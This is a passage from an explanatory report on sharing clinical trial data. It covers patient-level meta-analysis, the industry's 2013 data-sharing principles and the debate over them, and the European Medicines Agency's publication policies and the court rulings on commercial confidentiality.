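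The problem also occurs in real data. In trials of early hospital discharge after a stroke, comparing averages across trials suggested that patients with a carer gained less from going home early. When Fisher and colleagues compared patients within each trial, those with a carer seemed to gain more, though the result was not statistically significant.

Riley and colleagues examined whether the effect of blood-pressure drugs varied with age in ten trials with 28,581 patients. An analysis that mixed comparisons within and between trials suggested that treatment lowered systolic pressure by an extra 0.079 mmHg for each year of age (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.14). Using only comparisons within trials, they got 0.036 mmHg (−0.12 to 0.19), which gave no clear sign of a trend. But assuming a straight-line relationship had hidden an effect of age. When they allowed the relationship to curve,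 they found that treatment lowered systolic pressure by about 3 mmHg more in a 55-year-old than in a 40-year-old.

### Pools that came before the campaigns

Academic researchers began to combine trials in the early 1980s because many trials were too small to settle whether a treatment worked. In October 1984, a group of breast cancer researchers, later called the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, met in London to look at its first pooled results. According to CTSU, the Oxford trials unit, by 1985 the group had individual records for 16,500 women from 28 trials of the drug tamoxifen, including nearly 4,000 women who had died. The pooled data showed clearly that tamoxifen reduced deaths, which doctors had disagreed about.

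The same data also seemed to show that the benefit was concentrated in women aged 50 or over. Larger datasets later showed that this was misleading, so even patient-level data can give the wrong answer about age when it covers too few patients. The James Lind Library's *Early Breast Cancer Trialists’ Collaborative Group (1988)* records that the group's 1988 overview, which also covered chemotherapy, included 61 trials and 28,896 women.

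Because the group held a record for each woman, it could update the data with later deaths. In 1990 it asked its members to predict survival ten years after diagnosis. Clarke and colleagues report that none of the 78 who replied expected the early treatments to bring as much additional benefit between years five and ten as they did. The group is still at work, and a publication list from IBCSG (2026), a breast cancer research organisation, includes the group's new analysis of 15,000 women in 23 trials.

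Researchers in other fields copied the approach. One group pooled 42 trials of childhood leukaemia, covering 12,000 children. Another pooled 11 trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer and found that platinum-based combinations raised survival by 6.2 percentage points at two years but by only 0.8 at five. Two large new trials followed a 1995 analysis of chemotherapy for lung cancer. By August 2012 journals had published 829 patient-level meta-analyses covering some 18 million people, according to *Distribution and Epidemiological Characteristics of Published Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2014). Commercial sponsors had paid for at least part of 188 of them, so industry knew the method well.

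Investigators in these collaborations mostly shared their data only with colleagues they trusted, usually for one question. Rydzewska and colleagues note that anyone who wanted to use the data for something else often had to ask every investigator again. Many investigators also refused to share their data or could not find it. *Exploring changes over time and characteristics associated with data retrieval* (Nevitt, Marson and colleagues, 2017) examined 760 patient-level meta-analyses published between 1987 and 2015 and found that only 25% had obtained all the eligible data.

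Drug companies pooled data on particular diseases. By 2013 the Critical Path Institute, an American non-profit that helps companies with early drug development, ran a repository of placebo data that several companies had donated. Researchers had already used it to build a tool that simulates Alzheimer's trials, which lets companies compare designs before recruiting anyone (Alzforum's *Opening the Doors to Clinical Trial Data* describes both). Paul Aisen, who headed a government-funded network of Alzheimer's trials, told Alzforum that the extent of precompetitive collaboration was "enormous".

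PRO-ACT, an open database on the fatal nerve disease ALS, launched in December 2012 and held more than 8,500 patient records by the following autumn. The non-profit Prize4Life created it with data from academic trials and several companies. It opened two months after GSK's announcement, but work on collecting and standardising the records must have started before that.

No court or regulator forced companies to give data to these pools, so the pools are the best evidence that the scientific benefit alone can persuade companies to share. However, most new drugs for Alzheimer's disease and ALS had failed, so companies in those fields had fewer profitable products to protect and more reason to want help.

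### What standards, anonymisation and remote computing added

Common data standards made it cheaper to prepare many trials for sharing. If every trial stores age, dose and side effects under the same names and in the same units, one program can process all of them. Nisen and Rockhold explain that GSK began with about 200 international trials started since January 2007 because their data standards were more consistent. It planned to add trials going back to December 2000 within two years, so older formats made sharing slower and more expensive but did not prevent it. Paper records were harder still, and GSK warned that it might have to turn down some requests for them.

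Anonymisation let GSK give records to people outside the trial without asking thousands of patients for new consent. The company removed names and free-text comments, replaced dates of birth with ages and gave each patient a new code. It also shifted other dates. If a patient started the drug on 3 March and fell on 17 March, moving both dates by the same random number of days hides when the events happened but keeps the 14-day gap.

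GSK then destroyed the key that linked the new codes to the originals, to satisfy some European data-protection authorities. The breast cancer group could add later deaths to its records, but without the key nobody can do that with this copy of GSK's data.

Techniques for anonymising some kinds of data came much later. A head scan, for instance, can reveal a patient's face, and Vivli's *News & Events* for 2026 reports that PHUSE, an industry data-science association, has only now published a common guideline on anonymising scans.

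Secure remote computing let companies give researchers they didn't know access to data without handing over a copy. GSK kept its data in a "locked box" from which approved applicants could download only their results. Academic groups had relied on personal trust when sharing data.

But the locked system also stopped researchers from combining GSK's data with anyone else's. Nisen and Rockhold called this "the obvious downside", and it was serious because pooling trials from different companies was a large part of the scientific case for sharing. They wanted an independent body to hold everyone's data in one place. GSK's site reopened in January 2014 with other companies' trials, and by September 2016 it listed more than 3,000 trials from 13 companies, according to *Data Sharing at a Crossroads* (Rockhold, Nisen and Freeman, 2016). Rockhold and his colleagues suspected that differences in data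 standards still made the trials hard to analyse together.

When trials sit in separate locked systems, a researcher can still calculate d and v for each trial, export them and pool them. But Rydzewska and colleagues point out that the researcher can't easily recode outcomes to match across trials, or fit a single model to all the patients.

### Why rivals share control arms first

So far, companies that share data with rivals have mostly shared control arms. TransCelerate, a non-profit consortium of large drug companies, runs a platform on which its members share control-arm data. Its members spend a combined total of more than $130 billion a year on research and development. Use of the platform more than doubled in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *TransCelerate Highlights Digital Momentum and Global Collaboration in 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Without a starting figure, though,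 it is hard to say how much data the members exchange.

In 2026, AstraZeneca, Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Takeda contributed to a single dataset of 7,089 placebo patients from 11 Alzheimer's trials, spanning more than 20 years. The trials averaged 644 placebo patients each. If 5% of patients have an unusual form of the disease, an average trial would have about 32 of them on placebo, and the combined dataset would have about 350.

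Vivli and its partners have set up a $75,000 competition using the dataset. Up to 24 teams will study differences between the sexes, how fast the disease progresses and whether it has distinct subtypes. They must work inside Vivli's secure system. The winners will be announced in spring 2027, so nobody knows yet what the pooled data will show.

Control-arm data are useful to a competitor without revealing how well the new drug works or which patients benefit most from it. Suppose a company is planning an arthritis trial and expects its tablet to raise the response rate 15 percentage points above placebo. If it assumes that 20% of patients respond on placebo, it needs about 135 patients per group for an 80% chance of success. If the true placebo response is 40%, as in the earlier example, a trial of that size has only about a 70% chance. With pooled placebo records, the company would have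 known to recruit about 170 per group.

Control arms also carry less risk to a company's reputation, because nobody can use placebo records alone to accuse its drug of causing heart attacks. The exception is a trial that compares a new drug with a competitor's product, since the control arm then shows how the competitor's product performs.

When companies can't recruit enough people with a rare disease for a randomised trial, they can use placebo patients from earlier trials as a comparison group. Eichler's group listed this among the benefits of access. Nisen named placebo data as an obvious thing to share, and suggested that companies might also pool laboratory work on drug targets and then "let the winner get ahead with the best molecule".

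In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration considered another way to separate common knowledge from competitive knowledge. It asked for comments on publishing pooled data from whole classes of drugs, with the names of the drugs hidden. Researchers could have used such data to study a disease but not to check whether a particular product was safe. Control-arm pools have the same limit and would not have helped Nissen and Wolski or the Cochrane reviewers, who needed to know what happened to patients on the drug.

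### An old method and a late offer

By 2013 researchers had been pooling patient-level data for almost thirty years, so a new method can't explain why companies changed course. Supporters of the scientific explanation can reply that standards and remote computing had made sharing cheaper and safer, while rising trial costs had made other companies' data more valuable. This is plausible, but academics had pooled data in 1985 without most of those tools, and even Eichler's group was surprised that so few companies were sharing voluntarily.

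Eichler's argument also has a gap that might explain why they weren't. It shows that the industry as a whole would gain if everyone shared, but an individual company might still do better by keeping its data secret. If ten companies pool their trials, each gives one set and gets nine, but if the pool is open to everyone, a company can use the other nine without contributing. A company that has seen a drug target fail may even profit from keeping quiet while its rivals spend money on it. Limiting the pool to contributors stops companies from taking data without giving any, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hide failures.

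When Koberstein asked why a small company should join in, Nisen answered that "you have to give a little to get more back". At first GSK got little back from other companies. It required a free licence to use any invention that came out of its data, and researchers had to tell it about safety concerns, but its rivals didn't have to open their own trials. Roche joined the effort in 2013 and others followed. GSK's scientific interests explain why it wanted other companies to join better than they explain why it was willing to go first.

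## The case that companies conceded access to keep control

In 2012 and 2013 drug companies offered outside researchers patient-level data while fighting a European plan to publish study reports, which hold much less detail. Critics of the industry argue that companies could see they were about to lose control of their trial data, so they offered access under a scheme they could run themselves. Outside researchers would get the data but rival companies would not, so the data would not become precompetitive. This explains the companies' behavior better than public pressure or scientific benefit does.

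The industry's two main associations, PhRMA and EFPIA, announced that scheme on 24 July 2013. According to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Data Disclosure*, published the same day, the industry wanted to change the direction of disclosure so that companies could "retain control over who has access to the information".

### The five commitments

In the *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, companies made five commitments, effective 1 January 2014. The associations called them a voluntary baseline that any company could exceed. The phase 3 trials mentioned in the table are the large, late trials that companies usually run before they apply for approval.

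| Commitment | What companies promised | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers | Patient-level data, summary data and protocols, on request | Only for "legitimate" research by "qualified" researchers, and only on drugs and uses approved in both the US and the EU |
| 2. The public | Synopses of study reports, after approval | Only reports filed with regulators from 1 January 2014, with confidential passages blacked out |
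| 3. Trial participants | A factual summary of the results | Companies would first work out with regulators how to provide it |
| 4. Certification | A public statement that the company has the necessary procedures | The company certifies itself |
| 5. Journals | Submission of all phase 3 results, and of others with major medical importance | Companies only had to "consider" publishing the rest |

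Applicants for the arthritis trial's dataset would have to send the company a research proposal stating their hypothesis, their reasons for testing it, and how they planned to analyse the data and publish the results. They would also have to describe their qualifications, name their funders and disclose any conflicts of interest, including "potential competitive use of the data". If the company agreed, applicants would have to promise not to pass the data on, use them for anything else or try to identify patients. The company could add other conditions, such as requiring them to work only on its computer system or report any safety problem they found.

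Each company would set up a scientific review board that included some outside scientists or health professionals. The board would help decide whether applicants were qualified and their research legitimate, although the company could approve a request without consulting it. The company didn't have to release records if someone could plausibly identify the patients, and a consent form or a contract with a development partner could also rule out sharing.

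Companies evidently worried less about releasing trial information than about who would read it. In the arthritis example, the public would see only the synopsis, which doesn't mention dizziness, while an approved researcher could count every patient who had it. The associations added that qualified researchers might still get passages that a company removed from the public version of a study report.

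### No data for competitors

In the questions and answers at the end of their document, the associations said that companies were not committing themselves to share patient-level data with competitors, citing the risk of free riding.

The associations turned this concern into a test for every request. The company would check whether the applicant might use the data competitively. If so, it could assume the applicant wanted to help a rival drug win approval and refuse the request, without having to show that release would harm the company. The European Ombudsman had held the regulator to a much higher standard in the slimming-drug case.

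At least one company, the German drugmaker Merck KGaA, was blunter. Its policy, the EMD Group's *Standard on clinical trial data transparency*, includes the sentence "Data will not be shared with competitors."

The exclusion can't prevent all free riding, because companies expected researchers to publish their findings. If an academic obtained the arthritis data and reported that patients with poor kidney function gain almost nothing, a rival could read the article and leave those patients out of its own trial. But the rival would have to wait for an academic to ask the right question. It could not search the records for what it needed and keep the results secret, or submit the data to a regulator as its own evidence.

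At a workshop in Brussels in August 2013, EFPIA's director general, Richard Bergström, said that most of its members were "quite relaxed" about releasing study reports on most of their products. He estimated that about 10% of products were sensitive (Moran, 2013, *A Roadmap for Sharing Clinical Trial Data*). One of his examples was an old drug that a company has tested for a new use. This example is persuasive because the patent on the molecule has expired and the trial results may be the most valuable thing the company has.

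If Bergström's estimate is right, free riding is a good reason to protect some study reports, but not to make researchers apply for all of them. Neal Parker, a lawyer at AbbVie, offered a possible answer at the workshop. He thought release "has to be in the control of companies" because whether data are sensitive depends on the competition each product faces, which differs from company to company. He suggested that confidential material could even include details of side effects, a remark that spread on Twitter and reached the *BMJ*.

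### An alternative to the regulator's plan

The European Medicines Agency published its draft policy in June 2013, a month before the associations announced their principles. Under the draft, researchers who wanted patient-level data would have to submit a registered protocol, but Pink Sheet reported that the agency would not scrutinise it. The associations wanted companies to scrutinise such protocols. PharmaTimes' *EFPIA, PhRMA issue joint principles on clinical-data transparency* described their position as more restrictive than the draft.

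The industry openly presented its commitments as a substitute for other European proposals. In EFPIA's (2013) press release, Bergström called them "a responsible alternative to other proposals being put forth" in the EU. Two days later, Pfizer (2013) also called them a "responsible alternative to other approaches currently being discussed in Europe". PhRMA's president, John Castellani, argued that the indiscriminate disclosure proposed in Europe could damage public health, according to Scrip's *PhRMA chief defends 'alternative' data-sharing plan*.

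The draft cannot have prompted the work, however, because the associations had been planning the document since at least April, as Bergström said in eyeforpharma's *Richard Bergström Explains Transatlantic Joint Principles for Clinical Data Sharing*. EFPIA's board approved it on 24 June and PhRMA's on 18 July. Pink Sheet had already reported in December 2012 that the agency was pushing for patient-level data. Bergström admitted that the proposal was "coming quite late in the existing process" and hoped it would still shape the debate. The dates suggest that the associations were responding to a rule they had expected for months.

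PhRMA's actions in the United States are stronger evidence. On the day it announced the principles, it asked the Food and Drug Administration to reconsider the agency's proposal to release patient-level data with the names of the drugs hidden, and to support the industry's initiatives instead. PhRMA doubted that the data would stay anonymous and that the agency had the legal power to release them. It also objected that competitors could use the data to overcome problems in developing their own drugs.

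It also worried about patents. A rival might find in the released data that a blood test predicts which arthritis patients will respond to a drug, and patent the test. The company that had paid for the trial might then need the rival's permission to use a discovery made from its own trial data. A contract can prevent this by requiring a free licence to such inventions, as GSK's did, but that condition is much harder to impose on everyone who downloads a public file.

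So within a single summer the associations opposed plans from two regulators and offered the same company-run scheme in place of each. Moran's report on the Brussels workshop, which EFPIA has on its website, describes the aim as self-regulation that would "head off" the European plan. That wording is Moran's, but Bergström told the workshop much the same, saying that the regulator believed it had to control disclosure, while "we as the industry think we should do it ourselves".

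Jonathan Schur, an industry lawyer and partner at Dechert, doubted that the concession would work. He told Pink Sheet that the associations would have to change the whole context of the debate to stop the move towards disclosure without a gatekeeper. The European regulator did adopt a publication policy in October 2014, but it still does not publish patient-level datasets.

### What the companies had not promised

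News reports made the principles sound more generous than they were. Peter Doshi, who had spent years trying to get the Tamiflu reports from Roche, described the differences in an August 2013 letter to the *BMJ* titled *EFPIA-PhRMA's principles for clinical trial data sharing have been misunderstood*.

Some reports had said that independent panels would judge the requests. Doshi pointed out that the review boards only had to include some people who were not employees. The associations had set no minimum number of outsiders, who could have financial ties to the company. Companies did have to publish the outside members' names and any such ties, which would have let others judge how independent a board was. But when EFPIA surveyed 35 companies in 2020, only about half had done so. EFPIA explained that several companies shared data through a platform used by many sponsors, or in other ways the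 principles had not foreseen.

Doshi's second point was that the commitments applied almost entirely to future trials and set no standards for sharing data from the tens of thousands of completed trials behind drugs already in use. Ben Goldacre told the Brussels workshop that "this promise gets us nothing from the past". The first commitment is somewhat ambiguous, since it covers approved drugs without saying when regulators must have approved them. But EFPIA itself read it as Doshi did, because its survey listed data from trials before 2014 among the things that companies shared beyond the principles.

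Trials of unapproved uses were missing too. Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label, meaning for conditions or patient groups that regulators have not approved them for. The paroxetine trials in adolescents, over which New York sued GSK in 2004, tested such a use. Doshi noted that even GSK and Roche, whose policies extended to past trials, gave access only to trials of approved uses and of products they had abandoned. He quoted Deborah Zarin, the director of ClinicalTrials.gov, who feared that releasing more about some trials while others stayed inaccessible might perpetuate the bias in the published evidence.

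Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, said the principles "fall woefully short" and called instead for compulsory disclosure in a public database, as Intellectual Property Watch's *EFPIA, PhRMA Release Joint Principles For Clinical Trial Data-Sharing, To Criticism* (2013) reported.

### The companies' reply

Companies said they needed control to protect patients. Bergström's example was the patient narrative, a short account in a study report of what happened to one person, often someone who had a side effect. He told eyeforpharma that if a narrative describes a 35-year-old in Greater London with a rare disease, a reader may be able to identify the patient. The European regulator planned to edit such details out. Bergström thought this would mean rewriting huge numbers of documents by hand, and that it would be more practical to give the documents only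 to people who had signed an agreement.

This is a sound argument for managed access, and few critics wanted patient records on a public website without safeguards. But it doesn't justify excluding competitors, because a statistician at a rival company who signs the same agreement is no more likely to recognise a patient than a professor is.

Companies also said that reviewing applications would keep out bad science. An applicant who must state a hypothesis and an analysis plan in advance will find it harder to test 20 subgroups and report only the one that looks alarming. But the regulator's draft also required a protocol, so the disagreement was about who should judge it. The company that ran a trial knows it better than anyone, but also has a stake in the result of any new analysis.

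GSK, which was more open than most companies, still preferred its own system to the regulator's. A spokesperson told Pink Sheet that the regulator's plan would not ensure valid science and that the regulator would lack the resources to carry it out. The objection about resources had merit, as the regulator later suspended most of its publication of study reports for several years.

PhRMA warned the Food and Drug Administration that outside analysts might second-guess the agency's decisions without good reason, and that patients might then refuse treatments and vaccines they needed. The European regulator was less worried. Its senior medical officer, Eichler, conceded at the workshop that publication might bring more false analyses and health scares, but said "we can live with it".

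The industry argued that a trial is worth paying for only if the company can earn the money back, so sharing data in ways that helped competitors would eventually lead to fewer trials. It said managed access would give researchers what they needed without discouraging investment. Nobody at the workshop measured how far investment would fall, and the European regulator was still asking for "concrete examples" of the harm that publishing reports would cause.

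Critics also complained that the rules were voluntary. According to eyeforpharma, they were voluntary because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competing companies and because the scheme spanned two continents. Bergström said the principles would eventually bind EFPIA's members. By the time of the 2020 survey, a company had to follow them to join EFPIA or remain a member. The international industry federation, IFPMA (2017), recommended them as a common baseline for companies elsewhere.

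The industry's best argument is that no law required it to share patient-level data. In *Industry remains committed to clinical trial data transparency* (2015), a reply to an article in the *Economist*, EFPIA complained that the magazine had left out a scheme that went further than legislation required. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* (October 2023), by an academic team that wanted companies to do more, also found the industry associations' members ahead of the law, as well as ahead of universities. It noted that no US or EU regulation required sponsors to share patient-level data from industry trials. In 2013, however, the industry was trying to avoid a law-like policy that would have gone further than its own, so the comparison with existing law makes it look better than it should.

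Companies' later conduct also counts against the idea that they were only trying to keep control. In EFPIA's survey, 34 of the 35 companies said they shared patient-level data, and 27 said that in some circumstances they shared more than the principles required. These are the companies' own answers, which EFPIA updated after contacting those that fell short. According to EFPIA, by 2015 an independent panel or academic partner typically decided on requests, so many companies had given up a power that the principles let them keep. A company that merely wanted to block the European policy could have done only what the principles required, or lost interest once the regulator had adopted the policy.

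### Revisions in 2023

The associations revised the principles in June 2023. Companies should now consider publishing their results in open-access journals. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Pharma Trade Group Giants Update Principles on Clinical Data Sharing* (2023), the outside members of a review board should now be independent of the company, whereas in 2013 they only had to be non-employees. This stricter standard partly answers Doshi's first objection.

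Most of the limits stayed. Companies still promise the public only synopses, and applicants still have to disclose any competitive use. In a note to the new version, the associations repeated that companies "must be certain" that their proprietary information will not reach competitors.

The academic team's proposals four months later went much further, although its article discusses the 2013 version and not the new one. Its main recommendations were:

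- **Which trials.** Patient-level data from any trial that supported a drug's approval should be available at once, even if the company is still following the patients. More than half of the trials behind 115 cancer drugs had been ineligible for sharing.
- **Who decides.** Companies should say only whether a trial is eligible. Independent panels should judge the research proposals.
- **Public lists.** Companies should list which of their trials are eligible and which are not, with the reasons and the date when that will change. They should also keep a register of requests and decisions.
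- **Study reports.** Anyone should be able to download the full reports of trials submitted for approval.

Under these rules, a company could no longer refuse a proposal because it disliked the question. The team suggested that companies consider more open forms of access, but did not ask them to give competitors access to patient-level data. It also pointed out that most of its recommendations were already in practice at one company or another.

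The associations have not adopted the proposals as common rules. In August 2026, EFPIA's *Sharing clinical trial information* still listed June 2023 as the latest update.

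## Is trial data a commercial secret? The European regulator, the courts and new law

Drug companies could choose who read their trial data only while the law let them keep the data secret. In the European Union, a company still holds the copyright in its study reports and can object if a rival uses them to get a drug approved, but it can now rarely stop people from reading them once regulators have decided on the drug. Canada has gone somewhat further, while the United States still treats most such documents as confidential. None of the three routinely publishes patient-level data. An EU law in force since March 2025 will require companies to give approved applicants access to those data from 2031.

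### Documents on request

In December 2010, after the Ombudsman's finding in the slimming-drug case, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted Policy 0043, a new rule on requests for documents. It rests on Regulation 1049/2001, an EU law that lets any EU citizen or resident request any document an EU body holds. Under the process described in EMA (2024), the agency refuses to release documents on a drug it is still assessing if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision. Otherwise it asks the company which passages contain personal data or commercially confidential information. The company has five working days to answer with reasons, and the agency then decides what to release. The lawyer Ranson, in *Clinical Trial Data*, put the time limit for challenging that decision in the EU's General Court at ten days.

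Mondaq's *Transparency of pre clinical and clinical trial data in the EU* sets out companies' principled objection to this use of the 2001 law. Many of the documents in EMA's files come from companies that had to submit them, whereas other EU institutions mostly hold their own legislative and policy papers. A right to see how officials reach decisions doesn't obviously include a right to see a private company's research. But EMA bases its drug approvals on that research, so nobody can check its decisions without seeing the reports.

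### Two lawsuits and no verdict

By spring 2013, EMA had released about 1.9 million pages under the new rule. Then two American companies sued to stop it from releasing their study reports. AbbVie's reports were on Humira, its best-selling drug, which treats arthritis and Crohn's disease, and InterMune's were on Esbriet, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs.

Some of the requests for documents came from competitors. UCB, a Belgian company that sold a rival to AbbVie's drug Humira, had requested reports on Humira, and Boehringer Ingelheim, which was developing its own treatment for lung scarring, had requested reports on InterMune's. The companies' fear of free riding therefore had some basis, at least in that rivals thought the reports were worth reading.

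In April 2013 the president of the General Court issued two orders barring EMA from releasing the reports while the cases continued. Such orders are easy to defend, because a court can't make a published document secret again. In November the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set both orders aside and sent the question back to the General Court. AbbVie dropped its case in April 2014 after EMA accepted a redacted version of the reports, and InterMune's case also ended without a judgment. In October 2014 EMA adopted a much broader policy, although no EU court had yet ruled on whether a study report was a commercial secret.

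### Policy 0070

When EMA answers a request, it sends the documents only to the person who asked, as Henry-Eude (2025), in *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers*, notes in comparing the agency's routes to clinical data. Under Policy 0070, adopted on 2 October 2014, it publishes them for everyone. The policy covers three kinds of document that companies submit when they apply for EU-wide approval:

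- the clinical overview, in which the company discusses all its evidence
- the clinical summaries, which set out that evidence in detail
- the study report on each trial, with the protocol, a blank case report form and a description of the statistical methods

EMA publishes these documents even if it turns the drug down or the company withdraws its application. The policy covers applications for new drugs submitted from 1 January 2015, and for new uses of approved drugs submitted from 1 July 2015. It doesn't cover drugs that national agencies approved, or trials that companies never submitted to EMA. Anyone who wants an older report from EMA's files still has to request it.

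For the arthritis tablet, the public would get the summary tables but not the dataset, so it still couldn't tell how many patients had been dizzy.

In May 2014 EMA proposed that the policy let people read the reports only on screen. Researchers would have had to copy numbers by hand from thousands of pages, which is slow and leads to mistakes. Emily O'Reilly, who had succeeded Diamandouros as Ombudsman, objected, as did many researchers. In June EMA's management board agreed to allow downloads for non-commercial research.

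The final policy has two sets of terms. Anyone who registers can search and read the reports on screen, but may not save, print or photograph them. To download them, a user must give a name, date of birth and passport or identity card number, and have an address in the EU or use a third party who has one.

Both sets of terms ban using the reports in marketing applications and forbid "unfair commercial use" in general, but neither bans a competitor's staff from reading them. EMA's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) includes the drug industry among the intended readers, along with patients, journalists and the "curious/lay person". The industry's own principles, by contrast, allowed a company to turn down any researcher it suspected of helping a rival.

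The company that wrote a report can itself sue to enforce the terms. It would easily notice if a rival submitted the report to a regulator, but not if the rival used the kidney result to plan its own next trial. The terms also don't define "unfair commercial use", so even if the company found out, it is unclear whether learning from a published result would qualify.

### Taking one redaction through the test

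A company files two sets of reports with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), one for the agency's scientific reviewers and one for publication. In the second set, it marks the passages it wants to hide (Pink Sheet (2015) described the procedure when it was new). It must use a table to justify each redaction made for commercial reasons. EMA allows up to 84 days for the review of the proposed redactions and aims to publish the reports within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion on the drug.

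EMA's policy is that clinical data in general are not commercially confidential. An annex lists exceptions that EMA may accept, such as details of a company's own laboratory tests, advice from regulators outside the EU, and exploratory measurements meant to guide future research.

Suppose the investigators in the arthritis trial also measured a protein in each patient's blood at the first visit, to see whether it predicts who will respond to the tablet. The company plans to test this in a second trial. It wants to hide the sentence that states this aim, the description of the measurement, and the table of results. The contents of EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2017) list the grounds on which the agency rejects redactions, which amount to four checks:

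1. **Is the information already public?** If the company named the protein in a trial registry, the redaction fails. Suppose it didn't.
2. **Is it innovative?** If specialists already use the protein to choose treatments, the redaction fails. Suppose nobody has tried this before.
3. **Would publishing it serve the public interest?** Under the annex, a company can hide an exploratory aim only if it doesn't support a claim on the drug's label and played no part in weighing the drug's benefits against its risks. The protein meets both conditions.
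4. **Has the company given a relevant and sufficient reason?** "Competitors could benefit" would be too vague. The company explains that it needs data from the second trial before it can patent a blood test, and that publication now could prevent it from getting a patent.

The regulator accepts the redaction, and readers see black boxes labelled "CCI" (commercially confidential information) over those passages. The response rates and side effects stay visible.

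Suppose the company also wants to hide the table showing that patients with poor kidney function gain almost nothing. It could reasonably argue that publication would cost it money, since rivals would probably find this table more useful than the one about the protein. But the redaction would almost certainly fail the third check, because doctors need the result to decide whom to treat and EMA would consider it when weighing benefits and risks. The test protects some plans and methods, but rarely a result that matters to patients, even when that result is valuable to competitors.

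The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. A company can't hide the number of patients it recruited, but it may be able to hide the analysis behind that number, such as its estimates of how much pain scores vary or how many patients drop out. A rival could use those estimates to plan its own trial, just as it could use the pooled placebo data that some companies now share voluntarily.

Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that EMA rejected most of the commercial redactions companies proposed. In its report on the policy's first year, the agency said that only 0.01% of some 1.3 million published pages, or about 130, contained such redactions. In the Citeline article, an official at the drug company Janssen advised companies that the safest way to protect confidential information was to leave it out of the study report. If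 many companies follow that advice, regulators as well as the public will learn less from the reports.

If EMA and a company can't agree on what to redact, the company can ask the court for an interim order. Meanwhile, EMA publishes the company's version and replaces it if the company loses. Readers have fewer rights, since EMA does not publish its reasons for accepting a redaction and tells anyone who objects to one to make an ordinary request for the document. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) also records a newer reason for hiding results: early findings from a trial that is still running could reveal which patients received which treatment.

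Companies must also anonymise the reports. EMA does not let them remove all patient narratives, which the industry had said were too laborious to edit. They must anonymise each one and normally keep the names of the side effects. They can black out a whole narrative only if they show that nothing less would protect the patient. They may leave out lists of individual patients' abnormal laboratory results, but must anonymise and publish other individual listings in the main body of the report. The published reports therefore contain some patient-level data, though far less than a full dataset.

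### The rulings of January 2020

On 22 January 2020 the Court of Justice decided two cases about documents that EMA had agreed to release on request. In the first, the American company PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep secret a study report that another drug company had asked for. The report was on Translarna, PTC's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. In the second, MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology studies on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

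EMA had already proposed to black out parts of the Translarna report, including discussions with the American regulator and details of laboratory methods. PTC wanted the whole report kept secret. It argued that a rival could use the report as a guide to winning approval for a competing drug, and that each piece of information was valuable because of its place in the whole document.

PTC and MSD both wanted the courts to recognise a general presumption of confidentiality. EU courts accept such presumptions for a few kinds of document, such as merger investigation files. When a presumption applies, the institution can refuse a request without reading the document page by page, and the applicant has to show why it should be released. Otherwise, someone has to identify the passages whose release would cause harm.

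In 2018 the General Court ruled that no presumption of confidentiality covered the two companies' documents. Gerard Hogan, the advocate general who advised the Court of Justice on both appeals, thought that study reports should be presumed confidential, and recommended that the court rule for the companies.

The Court of Justice ruled against the companies on a narrower ground than the General Court had. It held that an institution may rely on a presumption where one exists but never has to, because the institution can always examine a document and decide what to release. EMA had done that, so the companies had no basis for complaint.

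The Court then applied much the same test for harm as the Ombudsman had in the slimming-drug case. A company that objects must explain to EMA, before the agency decides, what specific and foreseeable harm the release of particular information would cause. PTC had claimed that the whole report was confidential without explaining which of the remaining passages would cause harm, or how. The Court also rejected PTC's argument that EMA's decision-making was still under way, because EMA's assessment had ended when the drug was approved, even though makers of copies might apply later.

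After 2020 companies knew that the EU's highest court, and not only the Ombudsman, would apply this test. A company can still prevent disclosure if it identifies the harm passage by passage. The Court did not decide whether an agency could presume study reports to be confidential, because EMA had chosen to examine the documents instead.

### Publication stops and starts again

EMA opened its clinical data website on 20 October 2016, with more than 100 clinical reports, according to Citeline's *It's Started*. The reports covered two medicines and ran to about 260,000 pages. In the first year the agency published 54 applications, covering 50 medicines.

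EMA suspended publication of clinical data in December 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. In 2020 it made an exception for COVID-19 treatments and vaccines, and published the data from every kind of application for them. It resumed publication in September 2023, starting with drugs that contained a new active substance. According to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data for medicinal products*, the content of the policy stayed the same, but the deadlines changed. EMA had aimed to publish within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on a drug. It now aims to publish within 120 days of its own committee's opinion, which comes before that decision.

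Since May 2025, EMA has also covered other new applications and new forms and new uses of approved drugs. It excludes generics and biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs), although it published data on both in the first year.

*Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024) put the backlog that built up during the suspension at more than 1,800 procedures and compared two ways to deal with it. EMA could work through the backlog by date or priority, but this would take a lot of staff time and might leave people waiting for the reports they most wanted. Fernández López proposed, on the agency's behalf, that EMA instead publish an old set of reports when someone asked for it. This would direct effort to reports that someone wants, but reports with problems that nobody suspects would remain unpublished.

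EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) classifies 92 clinical data publication procedures by how companies anonymised the reports. Companies used qualitative methods in 40, quantitative methods in 31 and a mixture in 17, while the classification did not apply to the other 4. At 92 procedures a year, EMA would need almost 20 years to clear the backlog, even if it published no reports on newly assessed medicines. By 2026, the public could expect to see the reports on most new medicines within months, but not those on many drugs that EMA had assessed between 2016 and 2023.

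EMA could suspend publication because Policy 0070 is its own policy, but people could still request documents under EU legislation. Another EU law, the Clinical Trials Regulation, has applied since January 2022. For trials approved under it, companies must put study reports in a public database after the decision on a drug. Lawmakers stated in the regulation's preamble that the data in these reports should generally no longer be considered commercially confidential once that decision is made. Companies can use the same redacted report for this database and for EMA's website. As more drugs reach the market based on these trials, public access will depend less on EMA continuing its policy.

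### Patient-level data and the missing second phase

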